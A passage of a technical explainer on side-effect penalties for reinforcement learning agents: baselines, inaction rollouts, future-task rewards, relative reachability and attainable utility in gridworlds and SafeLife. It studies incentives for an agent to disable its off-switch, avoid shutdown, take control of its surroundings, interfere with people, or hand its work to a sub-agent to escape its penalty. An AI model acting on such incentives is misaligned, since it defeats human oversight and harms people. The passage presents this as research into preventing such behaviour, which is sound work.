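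In the numerical example, the agent now receives a penalty of about 0.5 once, when it takes the vase off the belt. On the next step, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so staying put adds no penalty. Putting the vase back would change that outcome and add a penalty of roughly another 0.5. The agent therefore leaves the vase alone, because its total is then about 49.5 rather than 49. It receives the penalty for an effect at the same time as any reward for it, and can't recover any of the penalty afterward.

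All the deviation measures that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline did well in both conveyor-belt levels, and for a time the baseline looked like the best choice.

Turner and colleagues interpret the three baselines as different assumptions about why the world suits people. The starting-state baseline makes sense if somebody had already arranged everything when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline makes sense if the processes under way at that moment will arrange things well without the agent. The stepwise baseline allows those processes to keep adjusting to what the agent does. For example, if office workers move their desks to make room for a robot, the inaction baseline is still an office where nobody has moved, while the stepwise baseline starts from the new layout.

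### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

A comparison that looks back only one step misses harm that takes longer than that to occur. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so the actual state and the baseline differ only in where the vase is. By the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing on that step, so the baseline also contains a broken vase and the agent receives no penalty for the break.

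Attainable utility partly accounts for the future, since a Q-value adds up all the reward the agent could still collect. But the Q-value is calculated as if the agent will act optimally from the next step on, which includes preventing the delayed effect. Turner and colleagues give the example of an off-switch that the agent has two steps to disable. The only auxiliary reward function gives 1 for each step the agent stays on. If the agent does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so they calculate a penalty of only 1 for disabling it immediately. If disabling the switch were compared with an actual shutdown, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 if γ is 0.996.

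The remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what would follow if the agent did nothing from some point on. The agent calculates the penalty for its last action as follows:

1. It takes its current state, which includes the effect of the action.
2. It uses a model of the environment to predict the baseline state, where it did nothing instead.
3. It predicts what would follow from each of the two states if it did nothing for one more step, then two, and so on.
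4. It compares the two predicted futures.

Turner and colleagues compared the futures at a single moment, nine steps in. This is simple, and they report that the exact length made no difference as long as it was long enough to include the relevant events. But a comparison at step nine misses a vase that breaks at step twelve. Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures at every step. They replace the value V_x of a state, which stands for reachability or attainable utility, with its rollout value:

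RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) · [V_x(s_0) + γV_x(s_1) + γ²V_x(s_2) + …]

Here s_0 is the state s, and s_k is the state after k steps of doing nothing. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, so RV_x is an average of present and future values, with later values counting less. The penalty is the same weighted sum as before, Σ_x w_x · f(RV_x(baseline) − RV_x(current)).

Suppose the vase will break two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, and the agent can take it off any time before then. Let V_x be the undiscounted reachability of a state in which the vase is whole. V_x is 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on in the future where the agent put the vase on the belt, and always 1 in the future where it didn't. The rollout values are 1 − γ² and 1, so the difference is γ², or about 0.98 if γ is 0.99. Without rollouts, the agent would compare only the first value in each sequence, and the difference would be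 zero.

A vase that breaks after n steps adds γⁿ to this part of the penalty. That is 0.37 after 100 steps and less than 0.01 after 500, so harm in the distant future still adds almost nothing. In a static environment, doing nothing leaves every state as it is, so the rollout value equals the ordinary one.

### The open door

Two years after the first version of their relative reachability paper, Krakovna and several co-authors turned against the stepwise baseline. In the future-task paper, they argue from the example of an agent that has to go to the store. It must open the door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase, so a careful agent would close the door behind it.

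Krakovna and colleagues show that an agent with the stepwise baseline has no reason to close the door, even with inaction rollouts. When the agent opens the door, it is penalized for the broken vase that the rollout predicts. It gets this penalty even if it later closes the door, because the rollout simulates the agent doing nothing after opening it. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent can leave for the store without further penalty. Closing the door takes an extra step and, if the measure counts all changes, adds a second penalty for saving a vase that would otherwise have broken.

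With the inaction baseline, the agent compares its situation with one where it never left the house and the vase is intact. It is then penalized for a broken vase until the episode ends, and it can avoid this penalty by closing the door.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives another, more serious example. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination and then keeps its speed unless the driver does something. Ahead, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. An agent with the stepwise baseline is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. When it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so it gets no penalty for driving on and would probably get one for stopping.

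In the comments, the researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that the example shows the agent needs to know more about what things mean, since killing a pedestrian is bad but startling a pigeon off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure should make the pedestrian count for more than the pigeon, while the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set up.

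Armstrong also took the example as evidence that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent judges a choice differently in advance than when it has to make it. While accelerating, the agent counts the collision against itself, but at the light it no longer does. In a follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, he concluded that such inconsistency comes from calculating the penalty by optimizing over the agent's own possible policies, as attainable utility does, rather than from resetting the baseline at every step. If he is right, going back to the inaction baseline would solve the open-door problem but would not make attainable utility time-consistent.

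He found a more direct way around the stepwise baseline in *Stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*. The agent builds a second agent to do the work and then does nothing at every step, so its own penalty is zero.

Another commenter asked why the agent couldn't just compare possible outcomes with the present, since hitting the pedestrian would surely count as a bigger change than braking. Turner answered that he often came back to this idea, but that it gives an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is currently on, so letting somebody switch it off would be an enormous change in what it can attain.

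### Which effects the agent should undo

Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are both forms of offsetting, since the agent reverses something it did earlier. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the effect being reversed is part of the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the store, and letting in wind or strangers isn't part of that task, so it should close the door. Taking the vase off the belt is the purpose of the other task, so the agent should leave it off. The stepwise baseline can't reflect this distinction because it removes the incentive for all offsetting.

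They propose returning to the inaction baseline, which they call the initial mode, and using the specified reward to protect the effects that belong to the task. Instead of rewarding the agent once for taking the vase off the belt, the designer would give it a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is intact. The agent would then lose this continuing reward if it broke the vase afterwards. They concede that a designer can't list everything an agent should not do, but they think it is reasonable to expect a description of the finished task, since that is part of saying what the agent *should* do.

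This works only if the reward outweighs the penalty. With a deviation of 0.5 for the rescued vase, as in the earlier example, the agent receives 1 − 0.5β for each step it keeps the vase safe and 0 once the vase is broken. It keeps the vase safe only if β is below 2. Under the stepwise baseline, β has no such limit after the rescue, because leaving the vase alone incurs no penalty.

There is little evidence on this question. The door and the red light are hypothetical examples, and none of the levels in the 2020 experiments tests whether an agent with the new kind of reward leaves a rescued vase alone. The argument against the stepwise baseline follows from the definition, so it doesn't need an experiment. Whether designers can write rewards that describe a finished task well enough is an empirical question and harder to judge.

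If they can't, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. After the rescue, the agent would compare its state with one where it had done nothing since collecting the 50. The vase is safe in that state, so putting it back on the belt would now increase the penalty. On the way to the store, the agent collects no reward until it arrives, so the baseline is still the house with the vase intact, and the agent still has a reason to close the door. The method requires rewards that arrive rarely and only for completing something. If the designer also gave the agent small rewards for progress, each would restart the baseline, making it behave more like the stepwise one. The method also needs rollouts at every restart, or the comparison would miss delayed effects of the agent's earlier actions.

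The inaction baseline has another disadvantage. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Markov property, which here means that the agent can calculate the penalty without knowing how it reached its present situation. For the stepwise baseline, the previous state and the last action are enough. The inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed since the start, because the imagined world keeps changing. Krakovna suggests picking one state at random from the inaction rollout and using it as the baseline throughout. Alternatively, the agent could calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of its whole policy with a rollout of doing nothing. It would need a complete model of the environment to do this, whereas for ordinary inaction rollouts it only has to predict what happens when it does nothing.

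Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, raise a more basic objection, that an agent might reverse changes it made long ago, when people and other agents may have made decisions based on them. They agree that a robot fetching groceries should close the door it opened, and they add that even unwanted offsetting may not do much harm if it happens soon. But suppose a robot once laid a temporary path to get materials to a building site, and people have since opened shops along it. The path was never part of the task, so the rule that tells the robot to close the door also tells it to remove the path.

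Naiff and Goel consider a compromise where the agent commits to a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close doors within that period but not to tear up old paths. The comparison would miss any harm that appears after the period ends, so the designer would have to know roughly how long side effects take to appear.

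### What counts as doing nothing

Both inaction baselines depend on what it means for the agent to do nothing. In a gridworld, it means staying on the same square, and the designer can include a no-op among the agent's actions. In other environments the meaning is less clear, and doing nothing is sometimes disastrous.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If it takes its hands off the wheel at any point, the car crashes. With the stepwise baseline, the agent always compares what it does with a crash, so it can spill coffee in the car without a penalty, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* points out a different problem, which rollouts create. Each turn of the wheel prevents a crash, so the agent can incur a penalty for steering at every bend. An agent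 that compared itself with a car that had never left the garage would not incur this penalty. Naiff and Goel extend the criticism to any task where a sudden interruption does harm.

A better default for the car would be to follow the road. But someone has to define that default for cars and a different one for surgical robots, which makes these methods less general than they were meant to be.

In a 2017 paper on low-impact AI, Armstrong and Levinstein avoided having to decide which action is neutral by comparing the world with one where nobody ever switched the system on. This definition applies even if the system has no action for doing nothing, but Krakovna and colleagues note that it is not straightforward to express as a policy an agent could simulate. Their own method leaves the choice of default to the user. For a program that answers in text, Naiff and Goel suggest an empty reply.

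Chance complicates the comparison further, because doing nothing can then lead to several different states. Krakovna and her co-authors imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the person from breaking the vase, and it should not break the vase itself when the person leaves it intact. If it compared the outcome with an average over what might have happened, it would incur nine-tenths of the usual penalty when the person broke the vase, so it would have a reason to stop the person. It should instead compare the outcome with a world where it did nothing and chance events turned out as they really did. A designer can do this in a simulator by reusing the same random numbers, but the researchers say it is unclear how to do it anywhere else.

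In the discussion under Krakovna's post, one commenter suggested that the penalty should depend on whether the default outcome is good or bad, since failing to brake for a pedestrian seems different from leaving a good situation alone. Krakovna answered that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what *should* happen. If somebody dies in a world where the agent was never deployed, the death is not part of the agent's impact. Judging defaults as good or bad would usually require people to supply their values for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid.

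Turner was more willing to put some of that judgment into the baseline. He suggested training a deliberately less capable policy and using it in place of the no-op, so the comparison would reflect what normally ought to happen. Such a policy might at least keep the car on the road.

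## Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Relative reachability and attainable utility rest on the intuition that an agent should keep its options open. Krakovna told AXRP in 2021 that relative reachability had originally seemed a bit ad hoc, because she had taken a formula that looked right and declared that it captured impact. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues first asked why side effects matter, then derived a formula from the answer.

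Their answer is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. Alice's robot can break the vase and still reach the door, but she may then ask it to put flowers in the vase. Nobody resets the room between the two tasks, so the robot would start the second one with a broken vase. On this account, it wouldn't matter what the robot broke if Alice were never going to use the room again.

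The designer can't write the later task into the specified reward, because nobody knows what it will be. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary reward for being able to do many possible tasks. They say this reduces the complex problem of defining side effects to the simpler one of defining future tasks.

### From a future task to a reward

To simplify the mathematics, they assume that one unknown task will follow the current one. In future task i, the agent must reach a goal state g_i, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. All other states give a reward of 0. Every state is a possible goal, and all are equally likely, so task i has probability F(i) = 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states.

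If the agent begins task i in state s and acts as well as possible, it can expect to collect

V_i(s) = E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps it takes to reach the goal. This is the reachability of g_i from s, as defined for the reachability penalties, so a goal the agent can never reach is worth 0.

The formula also has to account for when the future task will begin. Krakovna and colleagues use a standard interpretation of the discount factor, in which γ is the probability that the current task continues for another step. The task then ends at any given step with probability 1 − γ, and the agent has to start the next one from wherever it is. The auxiliary reward for being in state s is

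r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ_i F(i) · V_i(s)

where D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. The sum is the average value of all the future tasks the agent might get, and β is how much future tasks matter compared with the current one.

Because of the factor D, the agent has no reason to put off finishing. Suppose the average value of the future tasks is 0.6 in some state and γ is 0.9. An agent that stays there forever receives 0.06β at every step, for a discounted total of 0.6β. An agent that finishes its task there receives 0.6β at once. (In the version of attainable utility preservation that Turner and colleagues tested, by contrast, ending the episode incurs the full penalty.)

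Rewarding reversibility is the case where the only possible future task is to restore the starting state. Then F is 1 for that task, and the auxiliary reward is β · D(s) times the reachability of the starting state. With a uniform distribution, the starting state is still one of the goals, so the agent still loses reward for making it harder to return there. But it loses much less, because in a room with 51,200 states, the reachability of the starting state makes up only 1/51,200 of the weight in the average.

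### When the agent would rather protect its options than do nothing

An agent with this reward has a reason to stop a person from eating, because future tasks that involve the food become impossible once it is gone. Krakovna added, in a note read out during the AXRP interview, that such an agent could even benefit from taking control of its surroundings, because it could then prevent changes and keep people from closing off options.

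The 2019 paper had described interference only through examples such as the Sushi level. The 2020 paper defines it formally. The definition needs a baseline policy π′, which represents what happens by default, for instance always taking the no-op. The agent should deviate from π′ only for the sake of its task. So Krakovna and colleagues set the task reward to zero and ask whether the agent could still gain by deviating. The no-reward value of a policy π is the total auxiliary reward it collects from the starting state s_0:

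W_π(s_0) = E[r_aux(s_0) + γ · r_aux(s_1) + γ² · r_aux(s_2) + …]

An auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if some policy has a higher no-reward value than π′.

The paper's smallest example has two states. We can picture x_0 as a room with a meal on the table and x_1 as the same room after somebody has eaten the meal. The agent starts in x_0. Action a lets the person eat, which leads permanently to x_1, and action b keeps the room in x_0. The baseline policy always chooses a.

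From x_0, the agent has already reached the goal of task 0 and is one step from the goal of task 1, so the two values are 1 and γ. From x_1 they are 0 and 1. The first state is x_0 under either policy, so only the later rewards differ:

- Letting the person eat earns γβ · F(1).
- Preventing the meal forever earns γβ · (F(0) + γF(1)).

If both tasks are equally likely, γ is 0.9 and β is 1, these are 0.45 and 0.855, and the agent is better off keeping the food from the person. In general, the agent has an incentive to interfere whenever F(0) is greater than (1 − γ)F(1). To remove that incentive when γ is 0.9, the designer would have to set the probability of the task that needs the uneaten meal to about 9% or less. Changing the task distribution is therefore not a practical fix, even in a world with two states.

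### A reference agent that followed the default

Krakovna and colleagues instead give no credit for tasks that would have been impossible anyway. At each step, the agent estimates its auxiliary reward as follows:

1. It works out which state it would now be in if it had followed the baseline policy since the start.
2. It draws a future task at random.
3. It imagines two agents pursuing that task as well as possible. One starts from the actual state, and the other, called the reference agent, starts from the baseline state.
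4. Whichever arrives first waits at the goal for the other. The reward of 1 comes only when both are there, discounted by the number of steps that took.
5. It repeats this for several tasks, averages the results and multiplies by β and D.

The value of a task is now E[γ^max(n, n′)], where n is the number of steps the agent needs and n′ the number the reference agent needs. In a deterministic environment both numbers are fixed, and the value is simply the smaller of γ^n and γ^n′. With γ at 0.9:

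| Steps for the agent | Steps for the reference agent | Value of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.59 |
| never arrives | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | never arrives | 0 |

In the second row, the agent has put the goal two steps farther away than it would have been and loses 0.14. In the third, it has brought the goal closer but gains nothing, because it has to wait. The last row covers the eaten meal, where the goal is out of reach by default. The task is then worth 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by protecting it.

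Naiff and Goel write the same value as γ^n′ · γ^max(n − n′, 0). The first factor measures how easily the agent could have reached the goal by default, and the second discounts any extra steps it has added. In the second row, the product is 0.729 × 0.81. The same two-step delay therefore lowers the value less when the goal was already remote.

In the two-state example, the reference agent is in x_1 from the first step and can't get back to x_0. An agent that prevents the meal therefore no longer earns anything for task 0, and for task 1 it earns 0.9 instead of 1 because it is a step behind. Its later rewards add up to 0.405, compared with 0.45 for letting the person eat.

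### Why the default policy is now optimal

By the theorem, no policy in a deterministic environment has a higher no-reward value than the baseline policy. Because the larger of n and n′ is at least n′, γ^max(n, n′) is at most γ^n′. This bound holds for every task at every step, so it still holds after averaging over tasks and adding up the discounted steps. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so n equals n′ and the agent earns exactly γ^n′, the maximum, on every task.

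The proof adds up rewards over an endless sequence of steps, so it doesn't cover an agent that can end its task early. Suppose a person will eat the meal after step 4. Ignoring travel time and with γ at 0.9, an agent that does nothing gets credit for meal-related tasks only from step 0 to step 4, for a total of 0.41β. If it ended its task on step 1, it would receive the full β, because the meal would still be available by default then. This technically meets the definition of an interference incentive, but it is fairly harmless because it gives the agent a reason to hurry but not to take the food.

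The theorem's value also depends on how good the default is. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the default is to do nothing from the start, the car will probably crash, and the theorem guarantees that an agent with no task gains nothing by steering to prevent it.

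AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised another difficulty with Krakovna. The definition says which policy should be best when there is no task, but it doesn't rank the others. Once there is a task, the agent usually has to deviate from the default, and what matters is which deviation loses the least reward. For example, an auxiliary reward of zero everywhere would satisfy the definition, because every policy is then equally good, but it wouldn't protect the vase. Krakovna agreed that this was important and had no good answer. She called the definition the best precise one she could come up with and didn't think it was final.

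### The same incentives as relative reachability

In a deterministic environment, the repaired reward gives the agent the same incentives as the relative reachability penalty. For a single goal, relative reachability subtracts

max(γ^n′ − γ^n, 0) = γ^n′ − min(γ^n, γ^n′)

The last term is the value of the future task. Adding min(γ^n, γ^n′) to the agent's reward and subtracting the penalty therefore differ only by γ^n′, which depends on the default and the time elapsed. In the second row of the table, the agent either receives 0.59 or pays 0.14, and in both cases it is 0.14 worse off than if it had left the goal as close as it was. (Lindner and colleagues describe this as rewarding similarity to a baseline instead of penalizing deviation from it.)

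The equivalence is with the version of relative reachability that counts only losses and compares the current state with the state that would hold if the agent had done nothing since the start. The future-task reward shares that version's weaknesses. If the agent would by default be switched off and unable to reach any goal, every future task is worth 0, so the agent loses no auxiliary reward by disabling the switch.

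It can also give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues propose to prevent this by rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps collecting such a reward has a new reason to avoid shutdown, and that some tasks have no distinct state of completion.

Krakovna concedes that the paper doesn't introduce a new method. She told AXRP that its purpose was to give the existing methods more theoretical grounding, and that she found it reassuring to arrive at something so similar to them. Rohin Shah, who developed RLSP, also found the agreement encouraging when he reviewed the paper in his Alignment Newsletter. The agreement is not quite independent confirmation, though, because several of the same researchers wrote both papers, they chose goal states as the tasks, and they designed the waiting rule to remove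 a problem they had found while working on relative reachability.

The derivation gives meaning to parts of the formula that had none. The weight 1/|S| on each state was only a way of taking an average, and is now the probability that somebody will ask for that state. A designer who thinks the weights are wrong can therefore argue about which requests are likely. The formal definition of interference also lets researchers check any auxiliary reward for it, including rewards unrelated to reachability.

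### Why chance breaks the theorem

The last step of the proof requires n to equal n′ whenever the agent follows the baseline policy. If the environment is random, the agent and the reference agent can take the same actions and end up in different states.

In the example of the visitor who knocks over a vase 10% of the time, a future task that needs the vase whole is worth 1 if both agents have an intact vase and 0 otherwise, ignoring travel time. If the agent does nothing and only such tasks are considered, its vase and the reference agent's each survive with probability 0.9. The algorithm simulates a separate visit for the reference agent, so both vases are intact with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent keeps the visitor out, its own vase always survives, and the probability rises to 0.9. The agent therefore has an interference incentive again. Keeping the visitor out raises the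 expected value by 0.09, only slightly less than the increase of 0.1, from 0.9 to 1, without a reference agent.

If both agents met the same visitor and chance events turned out the same way for both, the value would be 0.9 whether or not the agent kept the visitor out. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues suggest refining the definition this way, by requiring the baseline policy to be optimal for each possible outcome of the chance events. This has the same problem as choosing a baseline state in a random environment, because a simulator can replay the chance events but nobody can replay them in a real room. Krakovna told AXRP that she had no satisfactory answer for that case.

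*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) handles chance differently when it measures side effects in a large gridworld with random dynamics. It runs the environment many times without the agent's actions, then compares the distribution of resulting states with the distribution after the agent has acted. An agent that left the visitor alone would match this baseline, with a broken vase in 10% of runs, and one that kept the visitor out would not. But an agent that kept the visitor out and then broke the vase itself in 10% of runs would also match. The comparison also takes a lot of computation and makes most sense at the end of an episode, so it suits testing better than training.

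### Results in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the reward in four kinds of deterministic gridworld. Sushi has the conveyor belt and the hungry person, but in this version the route that interferes with the dish is longer than the one that doesn't. In Vase, the shortest path to the goal runs through a vase. Box is the level where the agent can trap a box in a corner. Soko-coin, a variant of the box-pushing game Sokoban, has two or three boxes and the same number of coins. The agent has to collect every coin, and it can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into positions it can't recover them from. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the task itself is irreversible.

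They compared tabular Q-learning agents with no auxiliary reward, with a reward for reversibility, and with the future-task reward, both with and without a reference agent. The table shows the number of interfering acts per episode in Sushi and side effects per episode in the other environments, averaged over the last 1,000 episodes and 10 random seeds.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
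|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |

Only the agent using the full method did well in every environment where it could be run. Without the reference agent, the future-task reward led the agent to take a longer route so that it could remove the sushi. The reversibility agent left the sushi alone, but only because, as in the 2019 experiments, it couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did. In Soko-coin, the reversibility agent lost its auxiliary reward as soon as it collected a coin, and then trapped as many boxes as the agent with no auxiliary reward.

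The results are whole numbers because every agent converged to the best policy for its reward, which the researchers confirmed by computing that policy directly. The experiments therefore show what these rewards encourage in small worlds, and ten seeds are plenty for that. They provide little evidence about whether an agent that learns imperfectly would behave as well. Krakovna and colleagues call this version exact to distinguish it from a neural approximation, the only version that could run with three boxes. The exact version still averaged over a sample of 10 future tasks instead of all of them. It also learned the effect of the no-op (doing nothing) from experience, and assumed that the no-op changed nothing in states where it had never been tried.

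The experiments did not include relative reachability. Given the equivalence, it should have produced much the same behavior in all of these levels, so the results are evidence against rewarding reversibility but don't show that the future task method is better than relative reachability.

### Which tasks should count

Krakovna and colleagues chose the uniform distribution because it is simple, but it is a strange description of what Alice might ask for. In a museum with 100 statues, each either whole or broken, a goal state drawn at random has about 50 broken statues, which nobody would request. Their account of why side effects matter implies that F(i) should be the probability that somebody gives the agent task i, so nearly all of these goals should have a probability close to zero.

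A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues made the opposite complaint, using a museum as the example. The reviewer worried that the agent would need a separate future task for every statue, and that irreversibility would cover so many possible harms more easily. This isn't a problem when every state is a possible goal, because half of the goals require any given statue to be whole. It would be a problem if a designer replaced the uniform distribution with a short list of realistic requests, because the method relies on the strange goals to protect things nobody thought of.

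Another reviewer asked whether the agent would ever use eggs for breakfast if it might need them for a cake later. The answer depends on β. If using the eggs lowers the average value of future tasks from 0.8 to 0.4 and breakfast earns 1, an agent that finishes by making breakfast gains from it if β is below 2.5, ignoring the time it takes. Krakovna and colleagues avoided the paralysis the reviewer feared by choosing the highest β at which the agent still completed its task. But whether it is better to use the eggs now or save them depends on how likely a cake is, which the uniform distribution doesn't reflect.

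They suggest learning the distribution from human feedback, as they had for the weights in relative reachability. Krakovna told AXRP that another possibility is to define the goals over features that matter to people, and to describe states as coarsely as possible without losing any difference that people care about. Such a description could leave out the exact positions of the molecules in a vase, but might have to include its color. She thought good features might make separate weights unnecessary, but wasn't sure.

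Both proposals bring human preferences back in. Krakovna accepts this, and said she largely agrees with Shah that an impact measure can't be both useful and neutral about values. She cited Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water is ordinary, nobody minds, but if there is something special about it, the loss may matter, and the agent can't tell which without knowing something about what people want. She still thinks a separate term for low impact might have an advantage over learning the whole reward from people, because it would make the reward function easier to interpret.

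The other simplification is that every task consists of reaching one state. Krakovna and colleagues argue that more complex tasks often break down into such goals, since an agent that has broken neither of two vases can also do a task that needs both. The simplification is reasonable for detecting side effects. A goal state describes the whole environment, so in a room where nothing else changes, any irreversible act makes at least one goal state unreachable. It works less well for judging how much a change matters. Keeping a greenhouse warm all winter earns reward every day, but here a warm greenhouse is a state to reach once, and it counts no more than any other state.

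A reviewer also objected that the method requires an optimal policy for every possible goal, and wondered why anyone who had all those policies would still need help specifying rewards. Knowing how to reach every state doesn't tell an agent which states Alice wants, so finding the policies and specifying the reward are less alike than the reviewer suggested. But the method does require a lot of computation, and the exact version had already run out of memory with three boxes.

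## Estimating these measures in large environments

The exact future task method ran out of memory on a board with three boxes, and the other exact methods can't handle much larger environments. They store a separate number for every state or pair of states, and larger boards soon have too many. A 26-by-26 board whose cells can only be alive or dead has 2^676 possible states, or about 10^203. RLSP has the same problem because it works out every state the room could have been in at every step of Alice's past.

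Besides the memory problem, large environments rarely offer the perfect simulator that the gridworld experiments often relied on for inaction baselines. When events are random, an agent also hardly ever meets the same state twice, so comparing the reachability of exact states reveals very little.

Researchers have therefore replaced the tables with neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a program tunes on examples. It can estimate the value of a state the agent has never visited from similar states the agent has visited, but the estimate may be wrong. Turner and colleagues approximated attainable utility this way and measured the agent's side effects on large boards. The other groups used smaller boards, or tested whether an agent could learn a task rather than its side effects.

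### SafeLife and its side effect score

*SafeLife 1.0* describes an environment where side effects arise from the game's rules without a designer adding them. The boards follow Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell is alive or dead and all cells update simultaneously at each step. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbors, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three.

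Even simple patterns respond to damage in ways that are hard to guess. A two-by-two block of living cells is stable, since each cell has three living neighbors. Removing one cell leaves a gap with three living neighbors, so the cell grows back. Removing two leaves the remaining cells with only one living neighbor each, so the whole block disappears.

The agent walks around the board and can create or destroy a cell next to it. It also freezes the eight cells around it, so walking up to a moving pattern can disrupt the pattern. Depending on the level, the agent earns reward for creating living cells on blue squares or for removing red cells, and then it heads for an exit. Green patterns don't affect the reward, and many are fragile. Some levels contain a spawner, which creates yellow living cells at random.

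The side effect score compares the green cells with and without the agent's actions, averaging each arrangement over 1,000 further steps to allow for moving and random patterns. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two averages, which is the least total effort needed to turn one into the other. Moving a living cell by one square adds about 0.20 to the score, moving it by ten squares adds 0.96, and creating or deleting one adds 1.

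Researchers use this score only to evaluate the agent, not to train it. The designers say it would be cheating to penalize an agent specifically for disturbing green cells, because the test is whether the agent leaves cells alone without knowing which ones count.

Agents trained only on the specified reward became competent at the task within two million steps but still caused side effects. These fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals, but did not fall further as the agents improved at the task.

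The designers also tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In levels with spawners, this gave the agent a reason to destroy the new yellow patterns, because that brought the board closer to its starting state. The starting-state baseline caused the same kind of interference in the Sushi level.

### An auxiliary reward from an autoencoder

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues adapted attainable utility preservation (AUP) to SafeLife. Their earlier gridworld agents used auxiliary reward functions that gave every state its own random reward. That doesn't work on a large board because the agent can't use the reward of one state to predict the reward of a similar one, so it would need an enormous amount of experience to learn the Q-function.

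They needed an auxiliary reward that was arbitrary but learnable, and they took it from an autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder that tries to reconstruct the image from them. Here the encoder compressed the whole board into a single number. Training proceeded in four steps:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps to collect images of the boards.
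2. The researchers trained the autoencoder on those images. The encoder's output became the only auxiliary reward function.
3. The agent spent 1 million steps learning a Q-function for this auxiliary reward.
4. It then trained for 3.9 million steps on the specified reward minus the penalty. The auxiliary Q-function stayed fixed, while the penalty weight λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The penalty for taking action a in state s was λ · |Q(s,a) − Q(s,no-op)|. The gridworld version had also divided by the no-op total. The learned Q-function gives a value for every action, including the no-op, so the agent can calculate the penalty without simulating anything. However, the agent looks only one no-op ahead and has no inaction rollouts to catch delayed effects.

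The encoder learns to summarize shrunken images of the boards as a number that best helps the decoder reconstruct them. The researchers did not specify what this number should represent or that green patterns matter.

### Results on four tasks

Turner and colleagues compared this agent with one that had no penalty. Both learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. A third agent received a penalty based on roughly how many cells differed from the starting state. In most runs, the researchers trained each agent on eight randomly generated boards and scored it on the same boards.

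The table gives AUP's results relative to the agent with no penalty. The last column shows how the state-change penalty compared with AUP.

| Task | AUP: reward | AUP: side effects | State-change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | slightly higher | 27.8% | also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% | far fewer side effects, less reward |
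| Create cells, more green patterns | lower | 63% | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells near a spawner | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, but only modestly in two of them, where the cruder penalty protected the green patterns better. Turner and colleagues explain that nothing on those boards changes unless the agent changes it, so staying close to the starting state is almost the same as leaving the green cells alone, which is what the hidden score measures.

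That advantage came with lower reward. The state-change penalty treats moving a crate like any other change, even though the agent could easily move it back. AUP penalizes easily reversed changes only slightly, so the AUP agent had more freedom to work. When the board had a spawner, the state-change penalty failed completely. The board kept changing by itself, and the agent wandered erratically.

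The spawner task is therefore the best evidence for AUP, because it combines random events with a real choice between careful and careless routes. Part of the improvement there could be because AUP's episodes were only 67% as long as the unpenalized agent's, which left less time to do damage. But episode length can't fully explain AUP's results, because in the task with more green patterns its episodes lasted about 780 steps, compared with 472 for the unpenalized agent, and it still caused fewer side effects.

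The size of the effect also depends on which boards the generator produces. In the main experiment, the AUP agent caused 27.8% as many side effects as the unpenalized agent on the easiest task. In a later set of runs on the same task, with the default settings, it caused just over half as many and earned 98% of the reward. Side effects tended to rise as the agent trained on more boards. When every episode used a new board, a version with a 16-number encoder could still reduce side effects significantly without losing reward.

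Turner and colleagues noticed that AUP sometimes learned the task faster than the agent with no penalty. They suspect the penalty acts as a shaping reward, an extra signal that guides an agent toward useful behavior. This would be odd, because designers normally need to know the task to write a shaping reward, and the encoder had no information about the task.

An AUP run took about 8 hours on a graphics processor, only about 2 hours longer than a run with no penalty. The penalty only affects what the agent eventually learns, so the agent can still make harmful mistakes during training.

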